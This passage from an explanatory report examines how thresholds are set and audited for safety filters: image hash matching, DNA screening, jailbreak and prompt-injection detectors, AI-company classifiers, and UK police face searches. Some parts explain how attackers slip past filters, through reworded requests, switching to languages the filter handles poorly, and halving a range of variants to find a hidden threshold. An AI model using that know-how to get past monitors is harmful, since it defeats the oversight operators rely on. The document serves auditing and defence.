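A filter's operator could retrain on reviewed messages in the same way, but many of the labels would be wrong. Of the roughly 41 messages that the chat service's reviewers mark as harmful each day, about 25 are harmless. A second reviewer could read all 41 in under an hour and a half. If the second reviewer had the same error rates but made independent mistakes, only about one harmless message would still be labeled harmful, though three of the 16 harmful ones would be relabeled harmless. Uncorrected mistakes carry over into the model. In the experiment by Epping and colleagues, the yes-or-no labels missed 28% of cancerous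 cells, and image classifiers trained on those labels missed 24%.

The reviewed messages are also a biased sample, because the filter chose them. After a year, the operator would have about 186,000 labelled messages from the review zone but none from below the lower threshold. If attackers had a disguise that always scored low, the training data wouldn't contain any examples of it. The share of harmful messages would also be far too high, at 3.9% instead of 0.01%.

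Adding random passed messages to the queue corrects part of this bias if the operator weights each message correctly. Fifty a day would soon give the model a representative sample of ordinary harmless traffic, but reviewers would find a harmful message among them only about once every 500 days. Most new harmful examples would have to come from elsewhere, such as user reports.

The operator can measure reviewers' errors by giving them test messages with known answers. If their recall is about 80%, estimating it to within five percentage points at 95% confidence takes about 246 harmful test messages, or 25 days at ten a day. Measuring false alarms requires harmless test messages too. Making harmful messages seem common to reviewers takes many more test messages. To raise the harmful share to 25%, as in the first probe experiment by Becker and colleagues, the chat service would have to add 143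 harmful test messages a day, which is almost five hours of extra work. The operator also has to keep replacing test messages, since reviewers who recognised one would not judge it as they judge real messages.

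## How do systems in use set their thresholds?

The chat service's thresholds came from invented costs and workloads. Operators of real systems seldom publish a comparable calculation. The best-documented examples are filters that look for copies of known child sexual abuse images, because outside researchers have tested the hashes they use and one company, Apple, explained how it calculated its threshold.

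### PDQ

Facebook recommends treating two PDQ hashes as a match if they differ in at most 31 of their 256 bits. This limit is almost 12 standard deviations below the average difference between unrelated photographs.

McKeown and Buchanan also measured what happens to copies. They altered 250,000 photographs in several ways and compared each new version with its original:

| Change to the photograph | Average number of bits that differ |
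|---|---|
| Heavy JPEG compression | 2 |
| Enlargement by half | 6 |
| Windows thumbnail | 18 |
| Small watermark | 26 |
| Cropping 5% from each side | 83 |

A threshold of 31 should therefore find most copies that someone has only compressed or resized, but few cropped ones. Raising it to 100 would catch most cropped copies. But by a rough bell-curve estimate, about one in 3,000 comparisons between unrelated photographs would also match, so nearly every photograph would match something in a database of a million hashes. Other systems face the same trade-off as *PDQ*. *PHASER* notes that earlier research considered even a 1% false-positive rate too high for forensic work, because it would overwhelm examiners.

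### PhotoDNA

Microsoft developed PhotoDNA with the computer scientist Hany Farid in 2009, and hundreds of companies now use it. Microsoft hasn't published the algorithm, but researchers have worked out its main steps. The software shrinks a picture to 26 × 26 grey pixels and divides it into 36 overlapping squares. For each square, it records four numbers from 0 to 255 that describe the edges in that part of the picture. Researchers usually compare two pictures' 144 numbers by Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences. If every number differs by 12.5, the distance is 150.

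Microsoft doesn't disclose its threshold either. Steinebach (2024), in *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA*, suggested a distance between 150 and 175. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, later tested both values on 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces, with much worse results:

| Threshold | Steinebach: compressed copies missed | Steinebach: false matches | Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel: similar images missed | Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel: false pairs |
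|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | about 1% | none | 24.1% | 1 |
| 175 | about 0.5% | none | 17.8% | 32 |

The miss rates differ partly because the tests had different aims. Steinebach compared 2,000 photographs with compressed versions of themselves. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel counted 4,629 images that they thought should match another, including separate photographs of a person in a very similar pose, so some of the misses they recorded may not be failures to recognise a copy.

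The results on false matches are more informative. In the larger of his two tests, Steinebach compared 600 random photographs with a database of 160,000. The closest pair were colour and black-and-white versions of the same picture. The next closest, at a distance of 221, came from a series taken within a short time. By the rule of three, finding no false matches among 600 photographs shows only that the false-positive rate against that database is below about 0.5%. Steinebach warned that a service checking billions of images against a larger database might need a lower threshold.

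The face photographs form about 20.5 billion pairs, so this test was far larger. A threshold of 150 produced one false pair, a rate of one in 20.5 billion, and a threshold of 175 produced 32, or one in 640 million. The same number of photographs without people produced no false pairs.

### One in 50 billion

People discussing PhotoDNA in public often cite a false-positive rate of one in 50 billion. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel traced this figure to a 2019 report by Farid, in which he didn't explain how he had derived it. In 2008, Microsoft, Farid and the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children had drawn up requirements that included misclassifying no more than one image in 50 billion.

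Per comparison, the new test doesn't necessarily contradict this figure, because one false pair in 20.5 billion isn't clearly different from one in 50 billion. But the 2008 requirement is per image, and a service compares each image with its whole reference set. With a million reference hashes, the estimates by Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel imply that about one face photograph in 20,000 would match falsely at a threshold of 150, and one in 600 at 175. The estimate for 150 rests on a single false pair, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from a fortieth as high to almost six times as high.

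They also estimate that 0.51% of images in a set of 100 million would match falsely at a threshold of 150, and they call this rate prohibitive. That estimate is for comparing all 100 million images with one another. A platform compares users' uploads only with the reference set, so more uploads produce more false matches in total but don't raise the rate per upload.

### Error rates that companies report

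The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) collects error figures from companies that scan messages for abuse material. Most of them are shares of flagged or removed items, so they correspond to a false match rate in record linkage and not to a false-positive rate:

| Company | Error figure for 2024 | What the company divided |
|---|---|---|
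| Google | 0.54% (10 of 1,834) | Flags that reviewers rejected, by all automatic flags |
| Meta | 0.12% (1,800 of 1.5 million) | Items restored, by items acted on |
| Yubo | 13% | Flags on which moderators took no action, by all flags for grooming |
| Microsoft | none | Insufficient data |

These percentages aren't comparable. Google's reviewers checked the flags, whereas Meta's figure mostly reflects errors that users appealed. Google's figure covers hash matching, while Yubo, a social app, was looking for new images and grooming, which have no known copy to match. None of the figures shows how much abuse material the systems missed.

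We can still roughly estimate a false-positive rate by combining two companies' data. In 2024, Microsoft identified over 26,000 of 9.6 billion items as abuse material, or 2.7 per million. If a service flagged that share and 0.54% of its flags were wrong, as at Google, about one item in 70 million would be a false positive. Although far lower than the test on faces would suggest, that rate is far higher than one in 50 billion. The comparison with PhotoDNA is loose, because companies also use exact hashes, which almost never match by accident. The European Commission nevertheless repeats the figure of one in 50 billion for "some tools".

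### Apple's 30 matches

In 2021, Apple planned to look for known abuse images among photographs that users uploaded to iCloud. It relied less on a strict threshold for each photograph than on the number of matches in an account. Apple (2021) describes the process:

1. The phone computes a 96-bit perceptual hash, called NeuralHash, and compares it with an encrypted database. The database contains only hashes submitted independently by child-safety organisations in at least two jurisdictions.
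2. The phone attaches the encrypted result to the upload. Neither the phone nor Apple can read it.
3. Once the account passes a threshold of 30 matches, Apple's servers can decrypt the matching results, which include a small copy of each picture.
4. A second, independent hash checks those copies.
5. Human reviewers examine the pictures. If they confirm the match, Apple disables the account and reports it.

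Apple wanted the chance of wrongly flagging any given account to be below one in a trillion, even before the second hash and the reviewers. It had compared 100 million ordinary photographs with the database and found three false matches, and it found none among about 500,000 pornographic pictures of adults. To be cautious, it assumed a false-positive rate of one in a million photographs. That is about 33 times the rate it measured for ordinary photographs, although Apple describes the margin as two orders of magnitude.

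If errors are independent, the number of false matches in an account with n photographs roughly follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ = n/1,000,000. The chance of at least 30 is the sum of

e^(−λ) × λᵏ / k!

over all k from 30 upwards. This gives:

| Photographs in the account | Expected false matches | Chance of at least 1 | Chance of at least 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% | less than 1 in 10⁶² |
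| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% | less than 1 in 10³² |
| 5,700,000 | 5.7 | 99.7% | about 0.7 in a trillion |

A threshold of 30 therefore meets the target for accounts with up to about 5.7 million photographs. Apple says it assumed every library was larger than the largest real one, but doesn't say how large. A threshold of eight would have met the target for an account with 100,000 photographs.

The 30-match threshold also lowers recall for small collections. If the hash recognised 90% of known images, someone with exactly 30 of them would reach the threshold only about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰), and someone with fewer never would.

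### Objections to Apple's calculation

Open Privacy's *Revisiting First Impressions*, a critical reply to Apple, argues that Apple's test sample of 100 million photographs was small compared with the 4.5 billion that WhatsApp users sent each day in 2017. It adds that Apple did not disclose what the test photographs showed or how many hashes the database contained.

Apple's sample was large enough for its purpose if it was representative. With three false matches in 100 million, the true rate could plausibly be as high as nine in 100 million, still well below the assumed one in a million. The undisclosed details matter more than the sample's size. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found 12 false pairs with NeuralHash among their face photographs and none among photographs without people. They estimate that 0.06% of face photographs would falsely match at least one reference in a set of a million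 similar ones. At that rate, an account with 20,000 such photographs would average 12 false matches and have about one chance in 110,000 of reaching 30.

Apple's measurement is probably the better guide to ordinary photographs, because Apple tested the real database and few people's libraries consist entirely of frontal portraits. But the test on faces shows that some accounts can have a far higher risk than the average rate suggests, as the nurse on the chat service did.

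The calculation also assumes that false matches are independent. Suppose an account's 100,000 photographs form 2,500 bursts of 40 nearly identical shots, and either all the shots in a burst match or none do. If one burst in a million matches falsely, the account has a 0.25% chance of crossing the threshold, unless the system counts near-copies only once. If the account did cross it, the second hash and the reviewers would have to catch the mistake.

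Apple withdrew the plan after strong criticism over privacy and security. NeuralHash remains on its devices, and Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel say that Apple has reproduced all their results.

### DNA orders

In DNA screening, the percentage of similarity at which an order becomes suspicious usually varies between orders. Under the best-match rule, a provider flags an order that is a 92% match to a regulated gene if the closest harmless sequence is a 90% match, but passes it if a harmless sequence is a 95% match.

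Official guidance has focused on the length of sequence that providers must check. A 2024 US framework set this at 200 nucleotides (the letters of DNA), due to fall to 50 in October 2026, but a May 2025 executive order directed officials to revise or replace it. Checking shorter stretches can find smaller fragments, but it also makes accidental matches more likely. Specialists normally review flagged orders.

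Checking for resemblance to a known gene is a weaker test when software can redesign a protein. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) tested four screening programs on tens of thousands of computer-generated variants of 72 proteins of concern. The programs initially missed many variants, but after updates they flagged an average of 97% of those judged most likely to keep their function, reportedly with little increase in false alarms. The 97% isn't a measured recall for dangerous proteins, because the researchers didn't make the proteins and relied on a computer's prediction of which variants would work.

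### Default thresholds for text

Products that screen text for language models differ greatly in how they choose default thresholds. NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection* describes two checks based on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. NVIDIA explains where both thresholds came from, although the checks don't measure similarity, since neither compares a prompt with stored examples.

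The first check divides a prompt's length by its perplexity and flags values above 89.79. It tends to flag long, fluent prompts. For example, a prompt of length 1,000 with a perplexity of 10 scores 100. The threshold is the average score for a set of known jailbreaks. A few very high scores pull that average well above the median of 47.32, so the check catches only 31.19% of the jailbreaks. It also flags 7.44% of harmless prompts, which would mean about 74,000 false alarms a day on the chat service. The highest-scoring prompt in the data was harmless, so even a very high score doesn't prove that a prompt is a jailbreak.

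The second check looks for strings of improbable text at the beginning or end of a prompt. NVIDIA calculated the perplexity of 50 prompts from one automated attack method and set the threshold at the second-lowest value, 1,845.65, so the check catches 49 of the 50. The false-positive rate was 0.04%, or about 400 messages a day on the chat service. With only 50 examples, the check could miss up to 9% of similar attacks at 95% confidence, and NVIDIA's test didn't cover other attack methods. NVIDIA warns that both checks produce significantly more false positives on code and languages other than English.

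API7's *Semantic Screening Guardrails* describes a filter based on cosine similarity. The filter has no default threshold and rejects a configuration without one, because a score is meaningful only for the embedding model that produced it. The guide uses 0.47 in an example but describes it as "not a recommended value".

API7's measurements, in *Calibrate Semantic Screening Guardrails*, show what a customer might get after calibration. For each embedding model, the company chose the lowest threshold that refused no more than 5% of 40 harmless English prompts. It then tested prompts that were increasingly unlike the stored examples, with 15 prompts of each type:

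| Embedding model | Threshold | Recall: near paraphrase | Recall: same intent, reworded | Recall: same goal, unrelated wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-embedding-3-small | 0.47 | 100% | 53% | 20% |
| text-embedding-3-large | 0.43 | 100% | 67% | 40% |
| gemini-embedding-001 | 0.67 | 100% | 93% | 73% |
| qwen3-embedding-8b | 0.63 | 100% | 73% | 20% |
| bge-m3 | 0.61 | 100% | 67% | 13% |

All five models detected close paraphrases, but most missed the same goal expressed in unrelated words. Lowering the threshold wouldn't solve this, because in four of the models, 44% to 57% of attacks scored no higher than the highest-scoring harmless prompt on a related topic. The false-positive limit is also uncertain, since two refusals among 40 prompts could occur with a true rate of about 15%. Even a 5% rate would mean refusing 50,000 harmless messages a day on the chat service. API7 advises customers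 to combine the filter with other kinds of check.

WSO2, by contrast, uses a default threshold of 0.65 for every supported embedding provider and gives no error rates. Its sample configuration uses text-embedding-3-small. In API7's English test, the median attack scored 0.448 with that model, so a threshold of 0.65 would have missed more than half the attacks. A different list of phrases could give different results, and WSO2 tells customers to adjust the default.

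vLLM Semantic Router's *Jailbreak Protection* documents a threshold of 0.7 for a learned classifier, again without error rates. The instructions for version 0.1 contradict themselves. They correctly explain that a higher threshold gives fewer false positives and may miss subtle attacks, but then recommend a higher one for high-security uses. They also advise lowering the threshold if there are too many false positives, which would produce more of them.

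### Classifiers and probes at AI companies

The main safeguards that large AI companies describe are also learned classifiers. They are trained on examples of permitted and forbidden text, but don't look up the nearest stored example when a message arrives. Setting a threshold on their scores raises the same problems of base rates, calibration and changing traffic as it does for a similarity filter, but adding one example to a list doesn't directly change their decisions.

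Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes separate classifiers for prompts and replies. Language models generate the training data from written rules about what is allowed. In a test with 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts, the classifiers reduced the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They increased refusals of real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, which would be 3,800 messages a day on the chat service. That increase wasn't statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations, so the true effect on users was uncertain.

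The successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), uses two stages. A lightweight classifier screens every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a second classifier, which uses more compute and examines each reply together with the conversation that led to it. The system also uses linear probes on the model's activations. Anthropic reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on production traffic. If nearly all traffic is harmless, the false-positive rate is at most about 0.05%, and lower if some of those refusals were correct. The reported 1,700 hours of attempts to break the system test its resistance to determined attackers, not its recall on harmful messages in ordinary traffic.

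Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that probes for Gemini trained on short inputs often failed on long ones. New ways of combining the scores of individual tokens helped, as did more varied training data. They got the best balance of accuracy and compute by running a probe first and using a prompted language model for uncertain cases. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) also describes two stages for biological risks. A fast classifier first detects whether a conversation concerns biology, and a reasoning model then checks whether the content is allowed. The second stage is necessary because most questions about biology are harmless.

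### Published details compared

For the image hashes and text products, the published information is:

| System | Threshold | Basis | Published error rates | Review after a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDQ | 31 of 256 bits | Developer's recommendation | Independent tests of distances | Platform decides |
| PhotoDNA | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | 1 in 50 billion, method undisclosed; independent tests | Platform decides |
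| Apple, 2021 design | 30 matches per account | Assumed error of 1 in a million photographs | 3 false matches in 100 million | Second hash, then people |
| NVIDIA, length and perplexity | 89.79 | Average of known jailbreaks | 31.19% recall, 7.44% false positives | None described |
| NVIDIA, beginning and end of prompt | 1,845.65 | Second-lowest of 50 attacks | 49 of 50 caught, 0.04% false positives | None described |
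| API7 | Customer must choose | Customer's examples and traffic | Results for five embedding models | None described |
| WSO2 | 0.65 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | None described |
| vLLM Semantic Router | 0.7 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | None described |

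## What would an outside auditor need to check a threshold?

An auditor who sees only a false-positive rate can't tell how precise it is or whether the test used the software that is now running. Suppose the operator of the chat service reports a rate of 0.05%. If that figure comes from 5 flags among 10,000 harmless test messages, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.016% to 0.12%, which is 160 to 1,170 false alerts a day. If it comes from 500 flags among 1,000,000 messages, the range is only 0.046% to 0.055%.

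### The records behind a threshold

An auditor needs seven kinds of record, each of which can expose a different error:

| Record | Error it can expose |
|---|---|
| Frozen copies of the scorer and reference set | The operator tested one version and runs another |
| The threshold, its start date and the reason for it | The operator chose it after seeing the test results |
| The calibration data and their sources | Harmful messages among the "harmless" ones, or text that is also in the reference set |
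| Every raw score, with the decision | Miscounted errors, or many items tied at one score |
| The sampling plan, with each item's chance of selection | Reviewers never read low-scoring messages |
| The labelling rules, and what the labellers could see | Labellers copied the filter's decisions, or the definition of harm changed |
| A log of changes, including reversed ones | The operator tried a stricter threshold and withdrew it |

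The auditor can start by running a random sample of logged messages through the frozen scorer. If the scores and decisions match the log for all 300 messages in a sample, the log is probably wrong for fewer than 1% of messages. A mismatch suggests someone changed the software or threshold without recording it. The auditor can then count the flags at the threshold directly, which would have caught the error Xiao found in DonkeyRail's published rates.

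Some of these records are hard to keep. A company that rents its embedding model can't freeze it, but it can store a fixed set of test messages with their scores on each date. Users' messages are private. An auditor can recount errors from scores and labels alone, but has to read at least a sample of messages to check the labels.

### Two vendors with the same AUROC

Suppose two vendors each report an AUROC of 0.90. With vendor A's detector, 80% of harmful messages score above every harmless one, and the other 20% have the same spread of scores as harmless messages. With vendor B's, all harmful messages have the same spread of scores as the top-scoring 20% of harmless ones. Both AUROCs are 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90.

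| | Vendor A | Vendor B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Recall at a 0.05% false-positive rate | 80% | 0.25% |
| Recall at a 20% false-positive rate | 84% | 100% |

At the stricter setting, either detector would give the chat service about 500 false alerts a day. Vendor A's would catch 80 of the 100 harmful messages, while vendor B's would catch about one every four days. If vendor A ships the stricter setting and vendor B the looser one, a customer who compares only AUROC and recall will prefer vendor B, whose detector will flag almost 200,000 harmless messages a day.

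### Thresholds tuned to each test

Goehausen and Sousa, who tested their own company's detector, Gate, criticise some vendors of prompt-injection and jailbreak detectors for choosing a separate threshold for each test dataset, and some for not disclosing the operating points behind their published results. Vendors and researchers published the false-positive rate less often than any other measure in the competitors' results that Goehausen and Sousa collected.

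Tuning the threshold to each dataset gives misleading results because a customer normally has to use one threshold for all traffic. On BIPIA, a test of prompt injections hidden in other text, Gate, for example, had an F1 of 80.2% at its general threshold and ranked seventh of 16 systems. With a threshold tuned to BIPIA, its F1 was 91.9%, above the best competitor's 88.0%. But Gate's BIPIA sample had only 125 examples.

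Goehausen and Sousa report the tuned figures to compare detectors at equal false-positive rates, which is reasonable. They acknowledge that choosing a threshold on the same examples used for scoring slightly overstates the result. However, they omit the tuned figure when tuning would lower Gate's score, except in a separate comparison with one competitor, Lakera Guard.

They also give results for two general thresholds across all 16 datasets. The last two columns apply these rates to the chat service:

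| Gate's threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | F1 | Harmful messages caught per day | False alerts per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate limited to 1% | 95.4% | 1.0% | 97.4% | 95 | 10,000 |
| Highest F1 | 98.9% | 4.2% | 98.7% | 99 | 42,000 |

F1 is higher at the second threshold because about 73% of the test examples are attacks. On the chat service, that threshold would catch three or four more harmful messages a day and produce about 32,000 more false alerts.

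An auditor would still need to know which data Goehausen and Sousa used to choose the 1% threshold, because they describe the choice in two ways. In one, they searched the same held-out predictions they then scored, and in the other, they used separate validation data. The measured rate of 1.0% is an independent check only if they used separate data. They also say that the detector customers use was trained further on internal data, so its results may differ.

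### What linkage reports include

People who use linked data have a similar problem to auditors. One team links the records, and another analyses them without seeing the names and addresses. Doidge, Christen and Harron, in *Quality assessment in data linkage*, a guide on the UK government's website, ask the first team to provide at least:

- a detailed description of the linkage process
- for each record, whether each matching field was valid, invalid or missing
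- for each link, how well the records matched, such as the match weight
- totals for any errors found, including links removed during quality checks.

Where possible, the linking team should also supply the uncertain links, so that analysts can move the threshold and see whether their conclusions change. An auditor who has a filter's raw scores can do the same. Doidge and colleagues advise against using F1 to evaluate linkage, because comparisons based on it depend on how many links each method makes.

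An outside auditor needs errors reported by subgroup because a good overall rate can hide a serious bias. In one Australian study, 99% of mothers' and babies' hospital records were linked, but stillbirths and premature births were overrepresented among the unlinked records. An analyst who used only the linked records could have underestimated how common both were. In another study, some patients appeared to be in hospitals in different parts of the country at the same time. These impossible cases showed that false links were associated with premature birth and ethnic group. If the linking team had deleted them without keeping a record, analysts would have lost that evidence. Similarly, a filter's operator should keep a record of the flags that reviewers overturn.

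Two other guidelines cover communication. RECORD lists what researchers should report when they use routinely collected health data, including how they linked the data and checked the links. It also suggests a diagram showing how many people remain at each stage. GUILD recommends that data providers, linkers and analysts pass on the information the next group needs.

A safety version would also need to include recall for each family of attack and the date of each test, because linkage guidelines don't have to account for attackers. It would add the estimated base rate, the action that follows a flag, the number of successful appeals, and error rates by language and user group.

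These breakdowns require a lot of data. Confirming a false-positive limit of 0.05% in ten languages would take about 6,000 harmless examples per language, or 60,000 in total. Operators also seldom know their users' ethnicity or age, and collecting that information would intrude on privacy. They could instead recruit volunteers who agree to share this information and write typical messages.

### Legal duties to report error rates

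The EU's Digital Services Act imposes the most direct legal duty. It covers online intermediaries such as social networks and hosting companies, and those that moderate content must publish a report at least once a year. If they use automated tools, Article 15 requires them to describe the tools' purposes, accuracy indicators, possible error rate and safeguards. Small companies are exempt unless they run a very large platform. Platforms and search engines that the EU designates as very large, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must report every six months and break down the accuracy indicators by official EU language. They must also pay for an independent audit every year.

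Article 15 doesn't define the error rate or require companies to publish thresholds. Suppose the rule applied to the chat service, which automatically blocks 50 messages a day, 10 of them harmless. If the senders of two harmless messages appealed successfully, the operator could report an error rate of 4% based on appeals, although 20% of the blocks were wrong. Neither figure would include the 60 harmful messages that the filter didn't block automatically, of which it sent 20 to reviewers and let 40 through. The companies' figures on child abuse material in the previous section have the same weakness.

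The EU AI Act imposes stricter duties on "high-risk" systems, which include those used for certain purposes in hiring, policing and biometric identification. Their makers must state accuracy levels in the instructions and, where appropriate, describe performance for specific groups. Systems that identify people remotely by their faces must log each period of use, the reference database, the images that led to a match, and who checked the result. These requirements cover several of the seven records an auditor needs, but the list of what must be logged doesn't include the threshold. The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027. An ordinary chatbot filter generally wouldn't count as high-risk.

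The EU's AI Act has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models. Companies that make them must assess and reduce systemic risks, and a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how they can comply. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter give the AI Office a report on each model's risks and safeguards. The code doesn't set a standard error rate for filters or require companies to publish one.

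These EU laws don't cover British police forces. Their main relevant obligation is the Public Sector Equality Duty, which requires public bodies to consider how their decisions affect different groups but doesn't set a maximum error rate. In *Police*, a written answer to Parliament, Home Office minister Sarah Jones (2025) said the department had commissioned a test of its face-search software so that forces could check whether they were meeting this duty.

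### The UK police's face searches

UK police can compare a picture of an unknown person, often from a security camera, with about 19 million custody photographs. The software lists the closest faces that score above a threshold. If the person isn't in the database, anyone listed is a false match. A false match therefore affects someone in the reference set, whereas a chat filter's false positive affects the person who sent the message.

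The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes tests of this software, Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID 5.5. The laboratory photographed or obtained selfies from 401 volunteers, drawn from acting agencies and the police cadets. It searched for them among about 180,000 custody photographs, with equal numbers of women and men from Asian, Black and White groups. In 3,513 searches, the database contained another photograph of the volunteer. In 3,914 searches, it did not. These are the main results:

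| Threshold | Correct person found | Any false match | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

The last four columns show the false-match rate for searches with a photograph of someone from that group. At a threshold of 0.80, the rate was about 100 times as high for Black women as for White women, whose rate was 0.1%. Lowering the threshold to 0.70 reduced the ratio to about five but widened the difference from 10 to 57 percentage points.

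Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed the false matches, but recall then differed between racial groups. The software found the correct person in 97.9% of searches for Asian volunteers, 91.3% for White volunteers and 86.9% for Black volunteers. At 0.80, all three rates were around 99%.

The test found no false matches at 0.90, but by the rule of three the false-match rate could still be almost 0.08%, even if all 3,914 searches were independent. The searches came from only 401 people, so the upper limit could be as high as 0.75%. The police database is also about 105 times as large as the test database. If false matches are independent, a rate of 0.08% in the test would become about 8% in a search of all 19 million police photographs. The test pictures were generally of good quality, and the National Physical Laboratory says that other kinds of picture may need a different threshold.

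Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias, but reversed the decision the next month after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. According to the council's documents, the higher threshold had cut the share of searches with a possible match from 56% to 14%.

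These percentages don't show how many useful leads the police lost. If the laboratory's results at 0.90 applied to real searches, the correct person would be in the database in about 15 of every 100 searches, and the software would find that person in 14 of them. About 41 of the 56 results at the lower threshold would contain only false matches. But real pictures are often blurred, which lowers the scores of correct matches, so the higher threshold may have removed many correct leads. The police could have checked this by investigating a sample of the lost matches and recording how many were right. The documents that Wilding and Boffey describe report only how many searches returned something.

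The government published the laboratory's report in December 2025. Its *Summary* (2025) says the software was more likely to list some groups incorrectly "in a limited set of circumstances". It adds that trained staff review every match and that police must look for other evidence before acting. The Home Office had bought a new algorithm that it said could run without significant differences between groups, and planned to test it in early 2026. The police reissued their training and guidance, and the government asked the police inspectorate to investigate.

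The Home Office and the police chiefs' council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey the current threshold. But the *Summary* says that at the setting police used, the software found over 99% of people who were in the database. In the laboratory's test, the software reached that rate only at thresholds of about 0.80 or below, where at least 2.7% of searches for people outside the database produced a false match. Readers can therefore estimate an upper limit for the threshold, but not the false-match rate in actual use.

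The inspectorate reported in November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises a *Guardian* article, some investigators didn't know that a match was only a lead. In a few cases, officers relied too heavily on matches and acted inappropriately. The software was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. According to CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by a company that sells face-comparison software, the inspectors also reported that police made 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and that 74% returned at least one possible match. That is far above the 14% under the stricter threshold, though changes in the pictures or search settings could also have affected the rate.

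Human review therefore reduces the risk from a low threshold, but it isn't reliable enough to justify ignoring the false-match rate. According to the council's documents, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025. Nobody knows how many people police had questioned because of a false match.

### Publishing thresholds or showing them to auditors

Publishing a threshold can help people avoid detection if they can also calculate the score. For example, someone who has an image-hashing program and knows the distance limit can alter a picture until it no longer matches. The threshold is much less useful to someone who can't see the scores.

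Keeping the threshold secret also gives limited protection when users can see what the filter blocks. Suppose an attacker writes 1,000 versions of a request, each a little less like the original, and their similarity scores fall steadily. The attacker can test the middle version, keep halving the remaining range, and find the first version that passes after about ten attempts, without knowing the threshold. A monitor that alerts staff without telling the user doesn't provide this feedback, so there is a stronger case for keeping its threshold secret.

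The argument for secrecy is weaker for police face searches. A person filmed by a security camera can hide their face, but knowing whether the threshold is 0.75 or 0.80 would hardly help them avoid a match. The government already publishes thresholds for some live facial recognition, which checks passers-by against a watchlist. *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025* gives a threshold of 0.64 for an operation at Holyhead, where the watchlist had 1,942 people and the system saw 2,038 faces and produced no alerts. With no false alerts among that many faces, we can be fairly confident that the false-positive rate was below 0.15% under those conditions.

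Detailed error rates can be more useful to an attacker than the threshold. An attacker who knows that a filter catches 90% of harmful messages in English but 10% in Zulu can switch to Zulu. An operator could publish the overall recall with its uncertainty, the date of each change, and the false-positive rate for each language and user group, so users could still see whether the filter wrongly blocks their group more often. It could give auditors, in confidence, the exact threshold, the reference set and the recall for each family of attack.

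EU law already allows this division. Very large platforms can remove information from their public reports if publishing it would create serious security weaknesses, but they must give regulators the full reports. Their auditors must have access to the relevant data and keep it confidential. The code of practice for general-purpose AI also lets companies leave details out of published summaries if publishing them would weaken the companies' safeguards.

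Confidential access works only if auditors know what to ask for. In a later answer to Parliament, Jones (2026), also in *Police*, said the Home Office had received the laboratory's first findings in March 2024. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, did not learn of the bias until late November 2025, about 20 months later. Its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) called this disappointing, given its regular contact with the Home Office and police. A duty to promptly report significant test results and threshold changes would prevent such delays. In November 2026, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) announced plans for an independent watchdog, which could receive these reports.
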